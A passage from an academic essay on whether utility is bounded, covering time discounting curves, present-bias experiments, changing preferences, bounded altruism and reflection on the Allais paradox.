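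Discounting limits the value of the whole future if there is a fixed limit on the value of every year, but not necessarily otherwise. If a person's utility in a given year is the logarithm of what they spend, the utility of spending a big enough fortune this year would exceed any limit, however heavily they discount later years. The total can also be unlimited if the years keep getting better. If each year is 4% better than the last and the discount factor is 0.97, each year's discounted value is 1.04 × 0.97, or about 1.009, times the last one's, so the sum grows without limit. People who discount at this rate and value a year by the number of happy lives in it therefore have no limit if they think the population could keep growing by 4% a year.

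People also give less weight to the future because they might not live to enjoy it. Someone with a 3% chance of dying each year has a 97% chance of reaching next year, a 94% chance of reaching the year after, and so on, which gives the same weights as before. But these weights are probabilities, so they aren't evidence about utility. If the person were guaranteed to survive, the weights and the limit would disappear. Only impatience for benefits that a person is sure to receive can bound utility, and this impatience is hard to measure separately because people may doubt any promise about the distant future.

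### The shape of the curve

A constant rate often fits people's choices poorly. They may demand a lot of extra money to wait from today until next month, but much less to wait from the twelfth month until the thirteenth. Psychologists often get a better fit with the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. If every year is worth M before discounting, the total value of the next T years is approximately

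M × ln(1 + kT) / k.

Like the logarithm, this total has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. With k = 0.03, making a long future ten times longer adds about 77 years' worth of value, whether the increase is from 1,000 years to 10,000 or from a million to ten million.

George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed a more general curve in 1992, which we can write as 1/(1 + kt)^s. If s is greater than 1, the total is finite, at about M/(k(s − 1)). Otherwise it is infinite, as it is for the ordinary hyperbola, where s is exactly 1.

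Economists often use a simpler curve, called quasi-hyperbolic, in which the weights are 1, βd, βd², βd³ and so on. A person with present bias has a β (beta) below 1, which means they mark down everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion and then discount at a constant rate. The total under this curve is M(1 + βd/(1 − d)), which is finite whenever d is below 1. According to *Instantaneous Gratification*, David Laibson adopted the curve in 1997 from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who had used it in 1968 to model how much one generation cares about later ones.

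The table gives the value of futures of different lengths in which every year is equally good. Values are in units of one such year now, with d = 0.97, k = 0.03 and β = 0.75.

| Length of future | Constant rate | Hyperbola, s = 1 | Hyperbola, s = 2 | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 100 years | 32 | 47 | 25 | 24 |
| 1,000 years | 33 | 115 | 33 | 25 |
| 1 million years | 33 | 344 | 34 | 25 |
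| Endless | 33 | No limit | 34 | 25 |

Over ten years the constant rate and the ordinary hyperbola are almost impossible to tell apart, yet only the constant rate limits the total value of the future. Within the hyperbolic family, a tiny change in the exponent can determine whether there is a limit. With k = 0.03, an exponent of 1.01 limits the future to the value of about 3,300 present years, while an exponent of 0.99 sets no limit. These two curves differ by less than 2% in the weight they give to a year half a century away.

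The psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson fitted a curve of this kind to people's choices about money and usually found exponents below 1. If extra money has diminishing marginal utility, the exponents for utility are even lower. For example, if the utility of an amount x is √x, an exponent of 0.8 for money implies 0.4 for utility. Taken at face value, these results mean that most people's impatience puts no limit on the value of the future. But such studies use delays of a few decades at most, and the value people place on later rewards could fall much faster than the curve predicts.

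### Keeping to a plan

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked what kind of impatience would let a person keep to their plans. He assumed that the weight a person gives a reward depends only on how far away it is at the time. Suppose the weights follow the hyperbola with k = 1, with delays measured in months, and the person can have $20 on one date or $50 three months later. When the $20 is a year away, it is worth 20/13, or about $1.54, and the $50 is worth 50/16, or about $3.13, so they plan to wait for the $50. Once the $20 is less than a month away, they prefer it. On the day itself, the $20 is worth $20 and the $50 is worth only $12.50.

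With a constant rate this can't happen. The person compares $20 with $50 × d³, where d is now the monthly factor, and the result is the same however far away the two dates are. Strotz showed that only constant-rate discounting always keeps plans stable in this way. With any other curve, the relative weight of two dates changes as they approach, and the person will abandon some plans despite having learned nothing new and still valuing the same things.

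Consistency requires some people, but not all, to put a ceiling on the value of the future. An impatient person who applies the same discount curve at every date and always keeps to their plans must discount at a constant rate, so the future has a limited value to them as long as each year does. But someone who isn't impatient at all also keeps to their plans, and they can value an endless future without limit. So can someone who always gives the year that comes t years after 2026 a weight of 1/(1 + kt), even when 2050 arrives. It would be odd to care so much about 2026, but it would be consistent, because the relative weights of any two years would never change.

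Experiments suggest that most people don't discount at a constant rate. *Exponential discounting anomalies*, by Collins, describes a 1994 study in which Green and others offered people choices such as $20 now or $50 in three months, then added the same delay to both rewards. As the delay grew, people switched from the smaller reward to the larger one. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) started with rewards far enough away that people chose the larger, later one, then shortened both delays. Of 36 people, 34 switched to the smaller, earlier reward.

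The pattern depends on the reward and the length of the delay. The psychiatrist George Ainslie notes that people did not reverse their choices when researchers paid them small sums over a single session. They did reverse them when the reward was relief from a loud noise, or when the delays for money ran to weeks, months or years.

Money is an awkward reward for measuring impatience, because people rarely consume it on the day they get it. Someone who can borrow at 10% and save at 3% should base their choice between two payments on those rates, however impatient they are. Someone short of cash until payday might take $20 today without being impatient in general. Anyone who doubts that the experimenter will pay later also has a good reason to prefer money now.

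In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) avoided these problems by studying unpleasant work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of dull tasks that took about a minute each, such as copying out rows of blurry Greek letters. In the first week, participants divided the tasks between the second and third weeks at five exchange rates. Depending on the rate, each task done in the second week saved them between half a task and one and a half tasks in the third. In the second week they made the same decisions again, without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers then picked one decision at random to carry out. Everyone who finished got $100 in the seventh week, so putting off work didn't affect their pay.

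The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week when they chose a week ahead, but only 24.1 when they chose on the day. The estimate of β was 0.89, so they treated work a week away as about 11% less unpleasant than immediate work. When the same people divided cash payments between dates, β was 0.97, or 0.99 when estimated from only the three-week delays. People who were more present-biased about work were no more likely to be present-biased about money, so the two tests don't seem to measure the same trait.

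Some participants apparently knew they would be tempted to put off work. In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues let them choose whether their early decisions or their later ones would have a 90% chance of counting. When the choice was free, 59% favored the early decisions. Before this, these people had cut their planned work by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the rest. This is some evidence that they endorsed their original plans more than their later changes. However, about nine in ten participants wouldn't give up even 25 cents to make their early decisions more likely to count.

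The experiment may understate present bias, because each decision had only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the decision was certain to take effect.

*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined the results of 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimated β at 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). Both intervals are below 1, the value for no present bias, so the bias is clear in both cases. It was weaker for work than for rewards such as food and drink. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021), an earlier analysis of 220 estimates, also found present bias on average, with wide variation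 between studies.

These results are good evidence that people are inconsistent over time, but they hardly help to show whether the total value of the future has a limit. On the quasi-hyperbolic curve, β affects the size of the total, but whether it has a limit depends on d. In the Berkeley experiment, the estimate of d for work was 1.000 per day, which would mean no discounting beyond the initial drop. But the standard error was 0.004, and a discount rate of 3% a year corresponds to a daily factor of about 0.99992. The standard error is about fifty times the difference between that factor and 1, so an experiment lasting a few weeks can't measure discounting that slow.

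The estimates for money, by contrast, imply annual discount rates that are too high, between 40% and 140%. If people discounted their well-being at those rates, the whole future would be worth only as much as 1.7 to 3.5 undiscounted years. Hardly anyone would give up the rest of a long life for four excellent years, so these rates can't describe how people value their own futures.

### One life now or many later

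People who are impatient about their own rewards need not be impatient about saving other people's lives. In 1994 Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney reported surveys of about 3,000 American households on government programs to save lives. In a typical question, one program would save 100 lives now and another, at the same cost, would save 200 lives in 50 years. By varying the numbers and dates, the researchers estimated how many future lives people considered equal to one life today. The median respondent considered one life today equal to six lives in 25 years or 45 lives in 100 years.

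Valuing one life today as much as six lives in 25 years implies a discount rate of about 7.4% a year. At that rate, one life today would be worth about 1,300 lives in a century, but the median respondent required only 45, which implies about 3.9% a year. As with money, people seem to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

A generalized hyperbola through the two medians has an exponent of about 2. Saving one life in every future year, forever, would then have a finite value, about the same as saving 17 lives today. But many other curves pass through the same two points. Someone might feel that everyone who lives more than a century from now is equally remote, and give each of them the same weight of 1/45. The value of saving one life a year forever would then have no limit.

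The answers may also reflect beliefs about what the programs would achieve. Some respondents expected people in the future to find other ways of preventing the deaths. Someone who thinks medicine will probably have solved the problem by then has a good reason to save people now, even if they care about everyone equally. Their answer then reflects the probability that the program will make a difference rather than the utility of a future life.

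Shane Frederick tested how much the wording matters in a survey published in 2003. He asked people about present and future lives in several different ways, and the discount rates implied by their answers varied widely. Some versions reproduced the heavy discounting of the earlier surveys. But when Frederick asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most said the two were equally bad, which implies no discounting.

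A person could give both kinds of answer without contradicting themselves if they value present and future lives equally but doubt that a program can save people a century from now. In that case, they have no discount rate for lives, and the 45-to-1 ratio comes from their doubts. If they don't have such doubts, the two answers conflict, and they have no single discount rate that could limit the value of the future. Either way, putting a rate from one of these surveys into the formula M/(1 − d) would not show the most that the future could be worth to ordinary people.

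Frank Ramsey, who first worked out how to measure utility with gambles, thought reflection should remove the discount entirely. In 1928 he called it ethically indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, and blamed the habit on a weak imagination. Constant discount rates have consequences that are hard to accept over long periods. At 3% a year, saving one person today is worth more than saving four million people in 500 years. Few people who said that a death next year and a death in a century were equally bad would accept that comparison.

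Someone who gives up discounting for this reason loses the ceiling it placed on utility. They could still have a ceiling for another reason, such as thinking that extra lives add less and less value, but that ceiling would apply just as much to people alive today.

### Time to spend the money

Time might limit the utility of money more directly, because people need time to enjoy what they buy. In 1965 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people get utility from activities that combine goods with time, so an opera ticket is worth nothing to someone without a free evening. According to Tyler Cowen and Jack High (1988), Brito used this idea in *Becker's theory of the allocation of time and the St. Petersburg Paradox* (1975) to argue that a person with limited time must have a bounded utility function. The St Petersburg game would then have a finite value.

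The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brito's argument differently, as a claim that the coin flips might take too long. That objection is easier to avoid, because the house could instead throw a single dart at a line and give the first prize if it lands in the first half, the second if it lands in the next quarter, the third if it lands in the next eighth, and so on. Each prize has the same odds as with the coin, but the game takes only a moment.

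The argument about time to enjoy the prize works only if there is a limit to how much money can improve an hour. Suppose someone has 40 years left and is awake 16 hours a day, which gives them about 234,000 hours. If spending more than $1,000 an hour brings them no extra benefit, money stops being useful to them at about $234 million. But if the utility of each hour is the logarithm of what they spend on it, their utility has no upper bound, even though their time is limited.

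In *Time as the Ultimate Source of Utility*, Zeckhauser takes the extreme position that utility ultimately comes only from how people use their time. Even if this is true, it puts a ceiling on utility only if there is a limit to how good an hour can be. There may well be such a limit for pleasure, since a brain can presumably feel only so much of it at once. It is less clear that there is one for other things people want to do with their time. Someone who spends an hour signing a check that saves a thousand lives may feel much the same as if it saved ten, but they could still think the hour was far better spent.

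People can also leave money to their descendants, so Neugebauer doubts that anyone would turn down the larger of two enormous prizes. This is a good objection to saturation, though not to every kind of ceiling. It also weakens the argument from limited time, because there is no obvious limit to the number of heirs, even though each has only so many hours. If the person cares about all their descendants equally, the total can grow without limit as the family line continues. If they care a constant fraction less about each generation than the one before, and each generation is no larger than the last, the total is finite for the same reason that M/(1 − d) is.

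Cowen and High's own reply was a version of the St Petersburg game in which the player wins both money and extra time to spend it. Limited time then can't cap the value of the prizes, and they concluded that nobody had yet given a convincing reason to think that utility is bounded.

Impatience could be the missing reason for some players. Suppose the prize for heads on flip n is 2^n years of life, all equally good. Someone who discounts at 3% a year values even the longest prize at no more than 33 years' worth, so the game is worth less than that to them. The game also has a finite value for someone who discounts along the ordinary hyperbola, because each doubling of a long life adds only about 23 years' worth when k is 0.03. But larger prizes, chosen by Menger's method, would make the game's value infinite for them. The original prizes already make it infinite for someone who doesn't discount.

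## People whose preferences change

People can abandon a plan because they always discount the future unevenly, or because they now want something different. In the second case, a utility function that fits their choices today may not fit their choices in ten years, and their utility could be bounded at one age but not at another.

### Uneven impatience or a change of mind

In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) separated these two possibilities by asking students at the University of British Columbia for the smallest payment they would wait an extra week for instead of taking $100. At the start, they gave this amount for a choice between $100 now and a payment in a week (A), and for a choice between $100 in week 4 and a payment in week 5 (B). In week 4, they gave it again for a choice between $100 that day and a payment a week later (C).

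If A equals B, the student is equally impatient about near and distant delays. If A equals C, the student is equally impatient about an immediate payment on both dates. If B equals C, the student has kept to the original plan. Any two of these equalities imply the third, so students who break their plans must be more impatient about one delay than the other, or have changed between the two dates, or both.

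| Answers | Students | Kept to the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equal | 41 | Yes |
| B and C equal, A different | 15 | Yes |
| A and C equal, B different | 12 | No |
| A and B equal, C different | 25 | No |
| All different | 24 | No |

Of the 61 students who broke their plans, 49 had changed their answer about an immediate payment. A fixed discount curve, such as a hyperbola, can explain only the other 12, and just three of those were more impatient about a delay starting immediately than about one starting later. A one-dollar slip could misclassify a student, but when Halevy ignored differences that small, 47 students still counted as breaking their plans, and 36 of them had changed their answer about the immediate payment.

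Some of them may just have been short of cash, since of the 25 students who took the immediate $100 at every price on at least one of the two dates, only four did so on both. The 15 who kept to an uneven plan may have distrusted the experimenter at first or expected to miss a later class, which could justify the unevenness. They resemble the person in the last section who always measures delays from 2026. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in requiring consistency over time, but none in requiring near and distant delays to count alike.

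### How long attitudes to risk last

To find out whether someone's ceiling had moved, researchers would need to offer them the same gambles years apart and separate real change from noise. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running surveys in which 579,114 people answered questions about risk more than once. They estimated the reliability of each type of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Reliability was 0.61 for people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 for their reports of how often they did risky things such as smoking, and only 0.25 for choices between gambles and similar tasks.

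Utility is defined by choices between gambles, so this makes it harder to measure. If three quarters of the differences between people in such tasks are noise, a curve fitted to one session may fail a month later even though the person hasn't changed. The different measures also agreed poorly with one another. Even with a perfectly reliable measure, correlations like these would miss a change that everyone shared. If everyone became twice as cautious between 30 and 60, the correlation between their earlier and later scores would still be perfect.

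The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and other circumstances, not by changes in preferences. According to *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, one test of this idea found that attitudes to risk were stable, while a review of several studies found them moderately stable. The approach explains how students behave when they run out of cash better than it explains how someone changes after losing their faith or falling in love with gardening. Saying that the gardener always wanted a garden in old age would make the claim that preferences are fixed trivial, which is the same problem as building every impulse into a person's utilities.

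### What people expect of their later selves

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people are bad at predicting how their own preferences will change. In studies of more than 19,000 adults, some people predicted how much they would change over the next ten years and others reported how much they had changed over the last ten. At every age, people expected less change than people a decade older remembered. This was true of their personalities, values, and favourites such as music, food and hobbies. In a smaller study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

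The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected to the reasoning about favourites, as Berreby reports. Someone can be sure that some of their tastes will change without knowing which. If each favourite is more likely to stay the same than to change, their best guess for every item is "the same", even though several will probably change. Similarly, a person who thinks their personality score is equally likely to rise or fall by 15 points should predict no change, and will then be wrong by 15 points. But Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people directly how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. The gap between reported and predicted change appeared there too, and Ellenberg's objection doesn't explain it.

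Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticized the research for relying on people's memories of themselves. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly answered this with a separate survey that measured 3,808 people's personalities twice, about a decade apart. The agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, almost the same as the agreement between present and remembered personality in their own sample (0.51). The agreement between present and predicted personality was higher (0.65), so people expected less change than usually happens.

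Later researchers followed the same people over time and disagreed about the results. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of an American survey in which 2,390 adults rated their lives. About 36% expected too little change over the next decade, 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people don't have the illusion. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that people's ratings moved further, up or down, than they had predicted. They compared this to the lifts in a skyscraper, which are always moving though their average height hardly varies. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that the dispute was about whether the direction of a change counts or only its size.

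If only the size of the change counts, Ellenberg's objection applies again. Random error in the ratings also makes actual change look bigger than it is. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky 2017) followed two groups of young adults, one for a year and the other for four months. People changed much more than they had predicted, but the same problems apply to that result. However, they also expected more improvement on average than they got, which noise can't explain. They seem to have overlooked the chance of getting worse. The size of the illusion may also depend on culture. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young 2021) describes research in which Americans were more prone to it than Japanese people.

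People don't predict their own preferences accurately enough to establish what they will want later. If a 25-year-old is certain that no amount of money could tempt them to risk their life, that is evidence of how they feel now, but their preferences may change.

### Has the ceiling moved?

Suppose we do establish that someone's preferences have changed. At 30, their utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 1 billion), and at 60 it is n/(n + 1 million). At 30 they would give up saving a million people for certain in exchange for a 1% chance of saving a trillion, and at 60 they wouldn't do so even for a 49% chance.

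Whether the person's ceiling has fallen depends on how we scale the two formulas. As written, both have a ceiling of 1, and saving a single life is about 1,000 times as valuable under the second as under the first. If we multiply the first formula by a billion and the second by a million, no preference changes at either age, but saving one life then has a utility of about 1 at both ages, and the ceiling falls from a billion to a million. Every choice the person makes fits both descriptions, so we can compare the two ages only by assuming that something has the same value at both.

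One such assumption is that every self's scale runs from 0 to 1. This is an obvious choice if utility is bounded on both sides, because we can put the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1. If utility has no ceiling, nothing marks the top of the scale. The rule seems fair because it gives every self a scale of the same length, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst possibilities matters equally to a person at every age. That may be false, since someone may care passionately about almost everything at 20 and be mildly interested in a few things at 70.

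The rule also makes the weight of ordinary things depend on remote possibilities. Suppose a ruined career is a thousandth as bad as the worst possible outcome for a person at 20, and a tenth as bad at 70. On scales from 0 to 1, the career counts 100 times as much for the older self. The person may have come to care more about the career, or may just dread the worst outcome less.

### Choosing for a different self

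The comparison becomes urgent when a decision will itself change what the person wants. In a 2014 book on what she called transformative experiences, the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed the decision whether to have a first child. Paul argued that people can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they are one, and that becoming one may change what they value most. They therefore can't work out the utility of each outcome in advance. Even if they could, they wouldn't know whether to use their present preferences or the ones they would have as parents. Paul suggested that they decide instead by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

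One difficulty with this is that disasters are revealing too. A person who wants to discover what parenthood is like still has to decide how much that is worth compared with sleep, money and their present plans, which is close to the problem they started with. They could instead look at how similar people felt after having children. Paul worried that anyone who based the decision entirely on such evidence would be setting aside their own point of view on their life. That would be a real loss, though ignoring the evidence could do more harm.

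If a person's utility is bounded, there is a limit to how much better an unfamiliar experience could be for them. For example, if their present scale runs from 0 to 1 and their childless life is at 0.9, parenthood can add at most 0.1, however wonderful it is. But this limit is based on their present preferences, and the preferences they would have as a parent may not fit on the same scale.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in a 2019 book that people should take a weighted average of each possible outcome's utility for their past, present and future selves, then choose the option with the highest expected average. This gives a definite answer to Paul's question about whose preferences to use. But it requires measuring the selves' utilities on a common scale, and with bounded functions the choice of scale can determine which option comes out best.

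Suppose someone's utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 1 billion), and they will save ten million people over their career. A pill would change the formula to n/(n + 1 million), but would also make them less ambitious, so they would save only one million. If each self's utility is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the later self's utility is about 0.01 without the pill and 0.5 with it. If later selves get most of the weight, the person should take the pill and leave nine million people to die. If we instead rescale the utilities so that saving a single life is worth 1 to every self, the later self's utility is about 9.9 million without the pill and 0.5 million with it, so the person should refuse.

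In Pettigrew's method, the selves can have different weights, so someone could give little weight to a self that is so easily satisfied. But then they would be choosing the weights to get the answer they already wanted.

### The person who is 900 years old

A person's past can affect their choices even if their utility function never changes. Suppose someone's utility is

u = L / (L + 100),

where L is the total number of years they live, all of them good. They can have 100 more years for certain, or take a gamble that gives them 10,000 more years if it succeeds and immediate death if it fails. For a newborn, the certain option has a utility of 100/200, or 0.5, and success has a utility of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. The newborn needs a 50.5% chance of success to accept.

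Someone who has already lived 900 years has a utility of 0.9 if they die today. A hundred more years would raise it by about 0.009, and 10,000 more would raise it by about 0.091. They would therefore need only about a 10% chance of the 10,000 years to give up a certain hundred.

| Years already lived | Chance of success they need |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 80 | 36% |
| 900 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2% |
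| 1 million | 1% |

A person who valued every year equally, with no ceiling, would need exactly 1%. So as the person with a ceiling gets closer to it, they choose more like someone without one. Although they have little left to gain, the next 10,000 years lie on an almost straight part of the curve.

It isn't obviously unreasonable for age to matter here. Many people feel that someone who has had a long, full life has less to lose by taking a risk. The dependence on age becomes stranger when people are unsure of their own past. Someone who remembers a trillion happy years can gain at most about one ten-billionth from all the years to come. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the memories are false and they were born yesterday, that possibility alone gives another century an expected value of 0.0000005, which is 5,000 times as much as an endless future could add if the memories are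 true. They should therefore plan almost entirely for the case in which their memories are false.

The person could avoid all this by restarting the count, so that L is always the number of years still to come. They would then need a 50.5% chance at every age. But they would sometimes abandon their plans. Suppose a newborn knows that they will face the choice at age 900, with a 20% chance of success. They count all the years from birth, so they need only a 10% chance and plan to gamble. At 900 they restart the count, need 50.5%, and refuse, though they have learned nothing new. Restarting the count in this formula amounts to hyperbolic discounting, which makes people abandon plans for the same reason.

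One kind of ceiling avoids both problems. If utility is 1 − e^(−L/100), having already lived A years multiplies everything the person could still gain by the same number, e^(−A/100). This doesn't affect the comparison between the options, so they need a 63% chance at every age and never overturn a plan, whether or not they restart the count. This function is equivalent to discounting each year of life at a constant rate of about 1%. Whether the past matters therefore depends on how the curve approaches the ceiling as well as on whether there is one.

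### The ancient Egyptians

The same issue arises for altruists who put a ceiling on the total good in the world, because most of that total may lie in the past or far away. Jefferson McMahan raised the original version of the objection, which didn't involve gambles, in 1981 against the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends on whether the child would raise the average for everyone who ever lives, so they might have to study how well off the ancient Egyptians were before deciding.

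Wilkinson extends the objection to choices under risk, as in the earlier example where past lives reversed a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. Bounded utility can violate the principle that adding the same amount of value to every possible outcome of two gambles shouldn't change which gamble is better.

How much the past matters depends on the numbers. Suppose an altruist's utility is n/(n + 1 billion), where n is the number of good lives in all of history, and there have been 100 billion so far. They would prefer any chance above 0.001090% of adding a trillion good lives to adding a million for certain. If they then learned that 300 million Egyptians they had counted did not have good lives, the threshold would rise to 0.001093%, a change too small to affect any real decision.

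Distant galaxies could matter far more. If they contain 10^20 good lives, the figure falls to 0.0001%, which is what someone with no ceiling would require. With a big enough prize, the altruist would accept odds of nearly one in 100 trillion. If they had counted from zero, they would have refused any prize at odds below about one in 1,000. A ceiling on the good of the whole universe therefore does little to stop people from taking long shots if they think the universe is already full of happy lives.

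In an online discussion of Wilkinson's argument, one participant hoped that a good past would shrink the gains and losses from every present choice in the same proportion, leaving the choice unchanged. This is true of the exponential curve above, but not of n/(n + 1 billion), as the figures show. The exponential curve also has no floor, because it falls without limit as the world's total good becomes more negative. Apart from straight lines, exponential curves are the only continuous, rising utility functions for which adding a fixed amount to every outcome never changes a preference, and each is bounded on only one side. So if someone's utility function for the world's total good has both a ceiling and a floor, their preferences must sometimes depend on events that their choice doesn't affect.

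Another participant replied that the ceiling might be so high that all of ancient Egypt was worth one unit out of 10^100. The Egyptians would then be irrelevant in practice, but a ceiling that high would not explain why people turn down Pascal's mugger.

### Counting only the difference one makes

Perhaps the altruist should leave the Egyptians out and apply the ceiling only to the good their own choice brings about. To do this, the altruist must set the past aside before applying the function, and start from zero at each choice. Subtracting the utility of one option from that of the other isn't enough. Mark Colyvan's method compares gambles by their differences in this way, and it gives the same answers as ordinary expected utility whenever utility is bounded, so the past still counts.

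This seems to make preferences circular. Suppose the altruist is certain to rescue 500 million people, in 100 groups of five million. One group at a time, the altruist can swap the rescue for a ticket that has a 1% chance of saving a billion people. All the tickets depend on the same draw, so they succeed or fail together. With the function n/(n + 1 billion), a ticket considered alone is worth 1% of 0.5, or 0.005. Rescuing five million people for certain is worth slightly less, about 0.00498. Judging each swap separately, the altruist makes all 100.

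They now have a 1% chance of saving 100 billion people. Taken as a whole, this gamble is worth about 0.0099, so they would exchange it for saving 11 million people for certain, which is worth about 0.0109. Every step looked like an improvement, but they started with 500 million people saved for certain and ended with 11 million. They would rather save the 500 million, so their preferences form a cycle.

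The altruist can avoid the circle by taking into account the tickets they already hold. A second ticket adds only a third as much as the first, because it pays off only when a billion people are already safe, so the altruist would stop swapping long before the end. But this means once again counting the results of earlier choices towards the ceiling. The altruist could count everything they have done in their own life and nothing that anyone else has done, which would avoid the circle without letting the Egyptians affect their choices. Two people who cared equally about strangers might then choose differently in the same emergency, because one had already saved more people.

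## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Someone whose preferences go in a circle, like the altruist with the rescue tickets, might change some of them once they notice the circle. If everyone who reflected ended up with consistent preferences, we could ask whether those preferences imply bounded utility, whatever people's first answers were. Researchers have tested whether reflection makes preferences consistent, mostly with choices like those the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

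### The Allais choices

A person will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. They choose first between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them a millionaire for certain. They also choose D, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks much better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function over amounts of money allows both choices. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, A is better than B only if

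0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million),

and D is better than C only if the opposite is true. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the independence axiom they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, C is identical to A, and D is identical to B.

According to *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (2007), the most common explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight. The 1% chance of winning nothing matters a lot to them when the alternative is certain, but very little when they will probably win nothing anyway.

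Allais put choices like these to Leonard Savage over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952, and Savage violated one of the axioms he was there to present. Savage later decided his second answer was a mistake and switched to the equivalent of C. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais meant the choices as an argument about what a rational person may do, not as a description of how real people behave.

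*On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that the axiom requires the two choices to match but doesn't determine which one to change. Which one a person changes matters a lot for what we can infer about the shape of their utility function. Someone who settles on A and C, as Savage did, must think that the first $1 million is worth more than ten times as much as the next $4 million. Logarithmic utility flattens too slowly for that, unless everything else the person owns is worth about ten cents or less. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, which implies a ceiling on utility, someone with $100,000 would choose A. Someone who settles on B and D could easily have logarithmic utility. If most people resolved the conflict as Savage did, that would be some evidence that the utility of money flattens quickly, although it could still rise slowly without limit.

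### Hearing the arguments

In one of the first experiments on such second thoughts, published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Many did, but they may have been deferring to an expert sitting in front of them.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make imaginary Allais choices, then showed them a written argument for the answers they hadn't given. Those who had violated the independence axiom read Savage's argument for it, and those who had satisfied it read Allais's argument against it. Few people changed their minds, and violating the axiom remained the most common pattern.

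In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse published a repeat of this experiment with real money and 147 people from the University of Osnabrück. At first, 60 people violated independence, and 32 of them changed their choices to satisfy independence after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who had satisfied it at first, 33 violated it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of violations rose from 60 to 61. The initial violations were split about evenly between the two directions, but 50 of the final 61 were the kind that Allais had defended.

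These people did reconsider, but which way they switched depended largely on what they had just read. Some might have switched without reading anything. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) notes that people often answer differently when they face the same choice again very soon afterward. But Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's persuaded 36%, so the switching probably wasn't all noise.

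### Choosing the rules as well as the gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to find out what people wanted without arguing for either side. They first showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, pictures of rules for choosing between gambles. Participants could let each rule choose for them or choose for themselves. Someone who picked transitivity, and then chose gamble A over B and B over C, would automatically get A over C. The rules included six standard axioms and the opposite of each one, to catch people who would agree to anything.

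About 83% of the students picked the independence axiom, and 14% picked its opposite. They then made 33 choices between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Of those who had picked independence, 75% violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, people who had picked an axiom violated it no less often than people who hadn't.

The researchers then showed each student every conflict between the student's rules and choices. The student could change the choices, give up the rule, or leave the conflict alone, and any of the new decisions could determine their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, testing only independence and its opposite.

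| What people did about a conflict | Transitivity, students | Independence, students | Independence, online | Opposite of independence, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 66% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Gave up the rule | 5% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict alone | 17% | 47% | 40% | 41% |
| Made some other change | 12% | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Across all six axioms, the students changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and gave up the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. That seems right for transitivity. But when their choices conflicted with independence, the students most often left the conflict alone. People online were as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence, a rule that hardly anyone would defend, as to fit independence itself, so many of them may have been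 following whatever rule was on the screen.

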